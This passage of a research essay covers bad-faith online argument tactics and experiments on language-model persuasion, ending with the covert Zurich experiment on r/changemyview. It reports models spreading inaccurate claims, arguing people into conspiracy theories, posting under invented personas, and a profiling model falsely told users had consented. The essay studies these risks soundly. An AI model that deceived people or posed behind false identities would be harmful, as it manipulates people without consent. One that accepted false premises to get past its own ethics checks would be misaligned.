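Motives are hard to infer from comments. *What about building 7?*, an analysis of online arguments about the attacks of 11 September 2001, counted commenters' favourable and unfavourable mentions of other conspiracy theories. Theories about the Kennedy assassination got 23 favourable mentions and nine unfavourable ones, while theories about the moon landings got six favourable and 27 unfavourable. According to the paper, such patterns may reflect what commenters believed, or only which comparison suited their case.

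### Questions that change beliefs

The evidence on "just asking questions" is much better. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had people read newspaper headlines about named individuals. As *There was not, they did not* recounts, some headlines were accusations ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some were questions ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?") and some were denials. Readers thought worse of the person after a question or a denial than after a neutral headline, and both could do as much damage as the accusation.

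A year later, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, examined why this happens. They recorded interviews in which one student asked another leading questions that presumed she was either outgoing ("What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?") or shy. In the first experiment, 155 male students heard only the questions, only the answers, both or neither, and then rated how outgoing she was from 1 to 7. Those who heard neither gave her 4.40 on average. In the second experiment, with 198 students, the researchers told half the listeners that the interviewer had never met her and had drawn the questions at random from a fishbowl.

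| What listeners heard | Rating after questions presuming shyness | Rating after questions presuming she was outgoing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |
| Questions only, from the fishbowl | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Answers only, from the fishbowl | 3.87 | 4.89 |
| Questions and answers, from the fishbowl | 3.81 | 4.76 |

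The first row shows that questions alone moved the ratings by more than a point, although the listeners had not heard her say a word. They could tell that the questions were biased, and the more bias they noticed, the more extreme their judgements became, apparently because they assumed that the interviewer must know something about her. The effect disappeared once they learned that the questions had been drawn from a fishbowl.

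In Roberts's model, a question works by implying that the matter is unsettled. Swann's listeners took a leading question as a sign that the questioner had evidence. Both accounts can be right because they fit different kinds of question. "Is the cycle lane dangerous?" leaves the matter open, while "Why is the council hiding the night-time accidents?" presumes that there are some to hide. The fishbowl result suggests that the best reply to the second kind is to show that the questioner has no grounds for it. Only complaining that the question is loaded may not help, since listeners noticed the bias and were swayed anyway.

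The last two rows are less encouraging for anyone who answers a sealion. Listeners who heard her answers still judged her by them, even when they knew the questions had been random. Similarly, onlookers might judge the resident by her irritable messages, even if they could see that the man had provoked them with unfair questions. This is a guess, because the experiment was about shyness and used students who had no stake in the matter. Nobody seems to have repeated it with anger or credibility.

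Later experiments studied conspiracy theories instead of claims about people's characters. *Not Just Asking Questions* (Lyons, Merola and Reifler, 2018) compared the effects of stating theories about vaccines and genetic modification outright with the effects of only implying them. The University of Exeter's announcement, *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018), gives the main result in its headline and warns journalists against publishing everything and correcting it later. But innuendo is not necessarily more persuasive than a plain accusation. When researchers showed Americans stated or implied theories about the 2020 election, the increase in belief that they reported came from the stated version, which claimed that someone had rigged the voting machines.

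A question can have this effect even when the person asking isn't trying to persuade. Pollsters routinely ask people whether they believe conspiracy theories. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* tested the effect of such questions in a survey that questioned the same people more than once. Those who had answered a standard question about a theory were significantly more likely to endorse it a week later. This was somewhat surprising, because earlier research had generally found that taking part in repeated surveys changes people's views little or not at all.

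The increase did not occur when the question also offered an ordinary explanation of the event. On the town forum, "Did the council invent these figures?" might therefore do more harm than "Did the council invent these figures, or did the new kerb keep cars out of the lane?" A moderator or bystander could add the second half. This is also a fair test of the questioner's sincerity, since someone who is sincerely puzzled has little reason to object to the addition.

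### Whether to answer

Experienced forum users tell newcomers not to reply to trolls. Psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested the effect of replying in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read a debate with someone who rejected a scientific consensus, usually on vaccination and once on climate change. In one version, a Mr Miller said that nobody should have to take a vaccine unless it was 100 per cent safe. Either nobody replied, or a Mr Smith gave the facts about the vaccine's safety, pointed out that Miller was demanding the impossible because no medical product is completely safe, or did both.

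Miller's side of the debate lowered people's support for the behaviour that scientists recommended, most of all when nobody replied. Giving the facts and exposing the technique each reduced this drop by roughly a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Doing both worked no better than doing one. The psychologists found no sign that replying backfired, even among people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, the audience usually ended up less favourable to the behaviour than it had been at the start, even after hearing a rebuttal.

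Refusing a debate is best if a scientist's refusal would cancel it, which supports Eugenie Scott's advice not to share a stage with creationists. If the other side will speak anyway, staying away is the worst choice. An online thread is nearly always the second case, because the other side's post is already up, so somebody should answer it once.

The experiments provide no evidence for answering the same question seven times. They measured opinions straight after a short debate and did not measure the debate's toll on Mr Smith. His audience was also already listening, whereas a reply on a platform that promotes busy threads can bring the other side more readers. A sealion is also hard to rebut because he makes no claim that facts could refute. Exposing the technique still seems possible ("I answered that with the council's figures, and you have asked it again"), but the psychologists tested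 this kind of reply only against people who were making claims.

Another reason some people stay silent is that a rebuttal has to repeat the falsehood and may introduce it to readers who had never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested for this effect with 12 claims, each paired with a fact-check that repeated the claim and marked it true or false. The paper's subtitle calls the effect "elusive", which hardly supports letting a false claim stand to avoid it.

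The Erfurt experiments also offer some help against a Gish gallop. The psychologists found that most arguments against vaccination fall under five topics and use five techniques, so a speaker can prepare five answers instead of hundreds. But they did not vary the number of claims the denier made, and Scott's account of how the gallop works on an audience is plausible but still untested.

### How threads turn hostile, and who leaves

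The evidence on exhaustion and derailment mostly concerns open rudeness. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether circumstances can push ordinary people to troll. They recruited 667 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them a five-minute quiz. One group got easy questions and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The other group got hard questions, averaged 1.9, and was told afterwards that the typical score was eight. Everyone then commented on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton in the 2016 primaries. In half of the discussions, the first three comments were insulting.

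The researchers counted a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke, whether or not its writer meant any harm. Among people who had taken the easy quiz and seen civil comments, 35 per cent of posts were trolling. The share rose to just under half when either the quiz was hard or the comments were uncivil, and to 68 per cent when both were true. The 35 per cent figure is high partly because the definition is broad, and perhaps also because the researchers paid strangers to discuss an election under random usernames.

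Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com in 2012 and 2013, using posts that readers had flagged as abusive. About a quarter of the flagged posts came from people with no earlier flags. When none of the first four posts in an exchange had been flagged, a newcomer's post in fifth place was flagged 2 per cent of the time. That rose to 7 per cent after one flagged post and 49 per cent after four. Inflammatory news stories explain some of this, but the pattern held when the researchers compared exchanges under the same article.

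People also carried their anger into other discussions. Among users with previously clean records, those who had just been flagged were about twice as likely as those who hadn't to be flagged on their next post in a different discussion (4.6 per cent against 2.1). Taking part in an exchange where someone else was flagged had a much smaller effect. Someone who wants to derail a discussion may therefore need to provoke only the first few outbursts, because other people will add their own and take some of the anger to other discussions.

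We may learn more about sealioning from the hard quiz than from the insulting comments. Participants faced a task they could not finish and were then told they had failed, which is roughly how the man treats the resident. If his questions put her in a similar mood, we would expect her to lose her temper, given the experiment's results. But nobody has measured whether polite repetition has the same effect as a humiliating quiz.

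The experiment also could not show whether people give up, because it required everyone to post at least once. Participants in the worst condition wrote 29 words on average, compared with 44 in the best, but the difference was not statistically significant. Surveys provide some evidence that people withdraw. In 2017 the Pew Research Center found that 27 per cent of American adults had at some point decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online, and 13 per cent had stopped using a service for that reason. The survey relied on people's own accounts, and its examples of harassment ranged from name-calling to stalking and physical threats.

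To measure exhaustion by sealioning, researchers would have to follow a forum's regular users before and after a sealion targeted some of them, and compare those users with similar ones the sealion left alone. They could use the forum's records to see who posted less and who stopped posting. Without such a study, the claim that sealions drive people out of public discussion rests on testimony from targets such as those Claeys describes. Their testimony is credible evidence of what happened to them, but not of how often it happens or whether most targets come back the following week.

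### Campaigns that avoided argument

The Chinese government has enough staff to argue with its critics on a huge scale, but *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that its online commenters generally avoided doing so. Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had long assumed that these commenters argued with critics. They are called the "50-cent party", after a rumoured payment for each post. The study used a leaked archive of emails to and from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province, in which commenters reported the posts they had written.

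The archive held 43,757 posts, nearly all by staff of more than 200 government bodies, including the tax and sports bureaus. The researchers found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents. They read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. They classed about 80 per cent of the whole archive as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Commenters might have reported only their cheerleading to the office, so the researchers also examined 167,977 posts from 498 of the commenters' accounts. About 6 per cent of those were argument.

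The posts arrived in bursts, often when the authorities had reason to fear a protest. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from events that could bring crowds onto the streets. They say they could not measure how well this worked.

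They estimate that such commenters wrote 448 million posts a year across China, or about one in every 178 on commercial social media sites. They scaled this figure up from Zhanggong by assuming that officials elsewhere posted at a similar rate per internet user. The total could be well off without changing the main finding, because accounts in a random sample of 100 other counties also posted cheerleading and very little argument, in much the same proportions. The posts were meant to create a false impression of public opinion, but we can't tell from them how many readers took them for the views of ordinary citizens.

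Chinese internet users who tried to spot members of the 50-cent party tended to suspect people who argued for the government's position, but the real members posted about martyrs and mostly escaped suspicion. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people accused of belonging to the party, including a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank. The writer was arguing or taunting foreigners in 65 per cent of the posts and cheerleading in only 5 per cent.

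Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as an ally of the people it hoped to influence. According to the American indictment of February 2018, its Instagram account Woke Blacks told followers in October 2016 that they would be better off not voting than choosing "the lesser of two devils". This is concern trolling of the kind Tad Furtado practised on liberal blogs, and the account did not have to win a debate to do it. The indictment does not show whether the message stopped anyone from voting. The study that found no effect from the agency's Twitter posts does not settle this, because it did not cover Instagram.

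Researchers could fairly easily test how much a concern troll's false identity adds to the effect of a discouraging comment. They could show the same comment to members of a political group, telling some that a fellow member wrote it and others that an open opponent did, and then ask whether they still plan to donate or vote.

Well-staffed campaigns may have avoided debate for at least two reasons, which lead to different forecasts about language models. One is that arguing takes more skill and time. A clerk in a tax bureau can write twenty tributes to martyrs in an afternoon, but a debater has to read each opponent and find something to say. Models would remove that obstacle. The other is that arguing keeps people's attention on the critic's subject, in which case a government gains nothing from making arguments easier to produce. King and colleagues favour the second explanation, which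 fits the Clemson researchers' finding that Russian propagandists now try to change what people talk about. However, the Chinese case is an unusual test because the state's censors could also delete discussions that threatened to turn into protests.

Neither explanation applies well to a person who wants one resident to leave a forum. Distraction might bury her post about the cycle lane for a day, but she could write another the next day. To make her stop writing, someone has to keep replying to her, which takes much less effort with a language model.

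## How well language models persuade in controlled experiments

Several research teams have had language models argue with thousands of people, one at a time. These conversations shift opinions much more than the political advertisements on which Simon and Altay base much of their scepticism, though most of the effect fades within months.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can turn people against cycle lanes. They ask 1,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that their council should build fewer of them. They then randomly assign half the people to talk with a model that argues for fewer lanes. The other half, the control group, chat with a model about travel. Everyone then answers the question again.

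If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the group exposed to the model and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is ten percentage points. People sometimes change their answers just from seeing a question twice, so without a control group researchers would count those two points as part of the model's effect. An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by about ten points or that one person in five moved by 50, and it does not mean that a tenth of the group changed sides.

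### Debating a person or GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold 600 short debates, half against each other and half against OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers assigned each pair one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and told each participant which side to defend. Debaters had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

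GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive opponent. Compared with a human opponent who had no such data, it raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side by 81.2 per cent. That is equivalent to odds of 1.81 to 1, so when the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The true increase in the odds could plausibly be anything from 26 to 161 per cent. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which could easily be chance. Personal data did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

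The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it, but the significant result came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) change the P value from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and write that they cannot conclusively establish any added benefit from personalisation. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not that the data made it more persuasive.

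In every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, participants tended to finish more attached to the side they had been assigned to defend. The model's advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions. GPT-4 had little opportunity to persuade through length, because the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

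### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a far larger study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and persuaded people more than a written message did. Reading 200 words by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and talking with it moved opinion by 3.6 points more than that. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

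The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out which changes increased persuasion.

| What the researchers changed or compared | Difference in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o as released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Sending the best of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | +2.32 |
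| Sending the best of at least 12 draft replies (commercial models) | +0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each draft reply would change the reader's opinion, and used it to choose the best one. With drafts chosen this way, a small version of Meta's open-weight model Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator therefore does not necessarily need a large developer's permission or its best model to generate persuasive replies.

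Personal information made little difference however the researchers supplied it, and no method added more than one point. An operator who wants to turn the town forum against the cycle lane would gain more by telling a model to use plenty of facts than by researching the residents. Models told to use certain techniques that psychologists developed for human persuaders did worse than models told only to "be as persuasive as you can", including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences.

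The instruction to use facts worked best, and it also produced the most fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

Many of those additional claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. A typical conversation with that combination contained 22.5 claims, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate,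 compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation across all the conditions.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because models that must keep producing facts run out of true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

### Newer models against skilled people

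In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, against people skilled at arguing. These people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

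| Persuader | Effect on attitudes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The models also won over more participants who initially opposed the policy. After talking to a model, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21p.

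For coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This may help explain why GPT-4, limited to a sentence or two, had no clear advantage over people in Salvi's experiment unless it had personal data.

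Human persuaders would be at less of a disadvantage on a forum. The researchers disabled copying and pasting in the experiment, but forum users can paste in prepared answers and take an hour to reply. Few people will write 294 words every time, though, and anyone can paste in a model's words instead.

In September 2026 the researchers asked the same people for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

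These results weaken one of Simon and Altay's three objections, that political messages rarely persuade. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports similar effects in experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, with shifts of about ten points. The objection about attention still holds, because the 2026 conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and few voters will talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. However, someone who cares about a local dispute might well spend 14 minutes on a forum thread, and the fading of the effect matters less if residents are to vote on the cycle lane next week.

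### More claims and the Gish gallop

In her account of the Gish gallop, Eugenie Scott assumes that a speaker gains by making more claims than anyone can answer. The experiments partly support this. In the 2026 study, the average number of checkable claims in each condition predicted 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims predicted 75 per cent. Slowing and shortening the models' messages cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

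Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The second explanation resembles Scott's example of a listener who goes home thinking "Yeah, but" about a point that nobody rebutted.

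However, these conversations differed from a gallop in several ways. A galloping debater exploits an opponent's lack of time to impress an audience, and these conversations had neither an opponent nor an audience. Participants could question any claim they doubted and read the model's answer. Most of the claims were also accurate, whereas a gallop relies on weak ones. A dense argument can be made in good faith, as when a doctor gives a smoker twelve sound reasons to quit.

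It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from the claims themselves. The researchers never varied the number of claims alone, and the limits they placed on the models also changed the length and speed of messages. After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims but were not clearly more persuasive. A direct test of the Gish gallop would show onlookers a thread in which someone makes either three or twelve weak claims and a critic has room to rebut only two.

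### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them. They ran three experiments, whose plans they had published in advance. Each of the 2,724 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed at random to argue for or against the theory.

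The first experiment used a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | Average accuracy when arguing for | Average accuracy when arguing against |
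|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

These figures measure change from before the conversation to after it, because the experiments had no control group that had a neutral conversation. Each figure is therefore a little less certain, but the gap between people who heard opposite arguments is far too wide to result from answering the same question twice. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent.

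In the first two experiments, truth had no advantage on average, but it had some among people who changed their minds dramatically. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Yet participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger and newer, and it increased their trust in AI more. The researchers suggest this may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model was confirming their judgement.

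The instruction to be accurate cut the model's success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and barely affected its success in debunking them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began to and then presented facts against it. The instruction also reduced the effect when the model did argue for the theory as asked. This may seem to conflict with the finding in *Science* that invented information did not help, but a likely explanation is that both sides of an ordinary policy dispute have plenty of true evidence, while the case for a conspiracy theory often needs some false evidence.

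Even with the instruction, the model raised belief by almost five points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. On the town forum, a persona could truthfully say that the council paid for the cycle lane and compiled the accident figures, and that some accidents are never reported to the police. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but readers might conclude that the council had hidden injuries.

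Correcting the false claims more than reversed their effect on belief. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief ended up 5.8 points lower than before the participants had heard any argument, and in the second, 3.2 points lower. But the correction came immediately, while people were still taking part, and included an admission that the first model's claims had been misleading. Forum users who read a persona's false claims will rarely get a correction under all these conditions.

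### Models without instructions to persuade

The results so far come from models instructed to persuade people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested models without such instructions. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel.

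The researchers compared the resulting changes of opinion on 65 proposals with those from earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced information, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then ask for their views again. It is one of the closest real-world equivalents of the deliberation that political theorists describe.

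Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models, but the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others. Ordinary conversation with a model therefore seems to change people's opinions in roughly the same way as discussion with fellow citizens.

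Democrats and Republicans moved closer together in the polls, but the gap between them did not shrink in the conversations with models. Opinions became slightly more spread out after those conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents would, but they did not test this. Six of the twelve topics were also about chatbots, an odd subject for judging a chatbot's influence.

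The study suggests that a model's instructions matter a great deal in bad-faith debate. Someone who asks a chatbot about cycle lanes and someone who meets a persona on the town forum may be talking to the same model, but only the persona has been instructed to turn people against the lane.

### Arguments that sound agreeable

Models can also imitate the manners of good-faith discussion. Dönmez and Falenska (2025) studied this in *I understand your perspective*, drawing on Habermas's theory of communicative action. They took political posts from r/changemyview, where users award a "delta" to comments that change their view, and had three models write counter-arguments. They used software to detect nine kinds of social signal in the text, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing trust in the other person.

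Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with "I understand your perspective". Human comments that had won a delta seldom did this. They shared knowledge and pointed to something in common with the poster more often than either other human comments or the models' replies. Even so, when the researchers showed people 100 pairs of replies, a majority judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83 pairs.

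This is weak evidence of persuasion because the judges were guessing about someone else's mind, and nobody measured whether an opinion changed. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are several generations old, and only GPT-3.5-turbo was compared with human replies. The 2026 experiments with newer models suggest a larger role for information. When the researchers shortened and slowed the models' messages, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by almost twice as much as their ratings of how well the partner had understood them.

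The friendly opening may matter more for other tactics, since sealions have to stay courteous and concern trolls have to sound like allies. A model whose replies open with "I understand your perspective" by default already has the right tone for both.

### What the experiments leave out

The researchers paid people to take part, and everyone knew they were in a study. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven. This suggests many found the conversation interesting, though they had already set the time aside. People on a forum can scroll past, and may react differently to a stranger who approaches them uninvited. A separate experiment on r/changemyview tested models on users who had not agreed to take part.

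It is also unclear how people respond when they suspect that an AI is making the arguments. In Salvi's debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI tended to move further towards its side, though the researchers could not tell whether the suspicion caused the movement. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), a much smaller study, found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments.

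None of these experiments measured exhaustion or derailment. Each participant talked to a single partner for a few minutes, so there was no thread to derail or group of regulars to drive away. De Wynter and Yuan came closest, by accident. They gave GPT-4 Turbo formal debating rules, and in early tests it sometimes challenged every statement a user made. They limited its questions before the main study to make it debate more naturally. A study of sealioning could remove that limit and record how long people keep answering, when they lose their temper and whether they come back the next day.

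## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike the participants in those laboratory experiments, users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview had not agreed to take part in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team who said they were from the University of Zurich posted replies there written by language models, often under invented identities, and counted how many changed someone's mind. They reported that these replies changed minds three to six times as often as replies written by people. The team abandoned the study after an outcry, but an extended abstract and an archive of the comments remain.

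### What a delta means

*Winning Arguments* (2016) explains that when posters on r/changemyview change their view, they reply with a delta (the Greek letter Δ) and describe the change. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and ranks users by how many deltas they have earned.

A delta does not always mean that the poster reversed their view. *Change My View?* (2026) separates full reversals from modifications, in which posters qualify their view, and concessions, in which they only grant that someone made a good point. The Zurich team's own example is a thread in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of shortage subjects. One reply warned that unequal pay would cause resentment, and the poster gave it a delta for raising factors they had ignored. Another reply, which suggested paying all teachers more, also received a delta. The poster did not clearly give up the original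 proposal when awarding either delta.

The success rate of human commenters depends heavily on which comments one counts. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) examined 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, of which 38,165, or about 1 per cent, earned a delta from the poster. Posters answered only about one comment in seven, and 7 per cent of the comments they answered earned a delta.

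### How the researchers produced the replies

According to the extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023 to answer. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. These two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

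The models wrote 16 drafts for each post. A judge model compared the drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament until one remained. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content, and the team posted it from one of its accounts after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instruction.

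Many replies contained invented life stories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Another persona, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, was a false insider like the disappointed Democrat Tad Furtado pretended to be.

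### The reported results

The table gives the researchers' results. The last two columns compare each condition with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Experts are the users in this group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Source of the replies | Share that earned a delta | Plausible range (95% interval) | Share of regular users outperformed | Share of experts outperformed |
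|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Models, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Models, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

Profiling the posters, the part of the study that most alarmed users, probably did little or nothing to make the replies more persuasive. With about 160 posts in each condition, the personalised and generic replies differed by roughly two deltas, which could easily be chance. Laboratory experiments have also found that personal information adds little.

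Training a model on the forum's winning comments seems to have made it less persuasive. Perhaps the model learned to write like a successful human commenter and lost some of the advantages that models have over people, such as including more information. However, this condition used one model, while the others used three, so the training may not be the cause.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

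The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of machine reply, so those conditions are comparable with one another. They did not randomise the comparison with people. The human figure of 2.7 per cent comes from comments of varying effort, including one-line replies, that users wrote on posts they chose themselves.

The researchers took steps to make the comparison with human commenters fair. They counted only direct replies to the post, and they credited a reply if anyone earned a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it. They also report that the result held after adjusting for how soon each comment appeared. The comparison with experts is more informative than the comparison with the average user, because it excludes most of the careless commenters. The personalised replies still outperformed 98 per cent of experts.

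Even so, each machine reply was the best of 16 drafts, and few people write 16 replies and post one. This selection matters for judging how persuasive a model's typical comment is, but much less for judging what an operator could achieve, since an operator can select replies the same way. It may also explain only a small part of the gap, since selection added little to the effect of commercial models in the *Science* experiments.

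AI may also have written some of the text attributed to people. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes the human commenters were not using AI. In *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) write that some of the posters may have been bots, in which case the models were partly persuading other models.

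The treatment of deleted posts is more troubling. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, leaving 478. A poster who loses interest, or finds all the replies unconvincing, may be more likely to delete the thread and less likely to award a delta. If so, the results overstate how often the replies persuaded posters. The researchers do not say whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments.

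A public tally suggests that this could matter. The researchers told the forum that their accounts had won 137 deltas, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total number of comments as 1,783. The overall rate was therefore 7.7 per cent, lower than in any of the three conditions. If the conditions were about equal in size, the 478 posts in the analysis won about 70 deltas, and the other 1,305 comments won about 67. The excluded comments would then have had a success rate of about 5 per cent, roughly a third of the rate for the posts in the analysis.

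The tally is also an imperfect measure, since it may include follow-up remarks that nobody would expect to earn a delta and comments that Reddit had hidden from other users. Even so, it is nearly three times the human baseline. The models probably won deltas more often than the forum's average commenter, but the sixfold advantage is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Winning with false testimony

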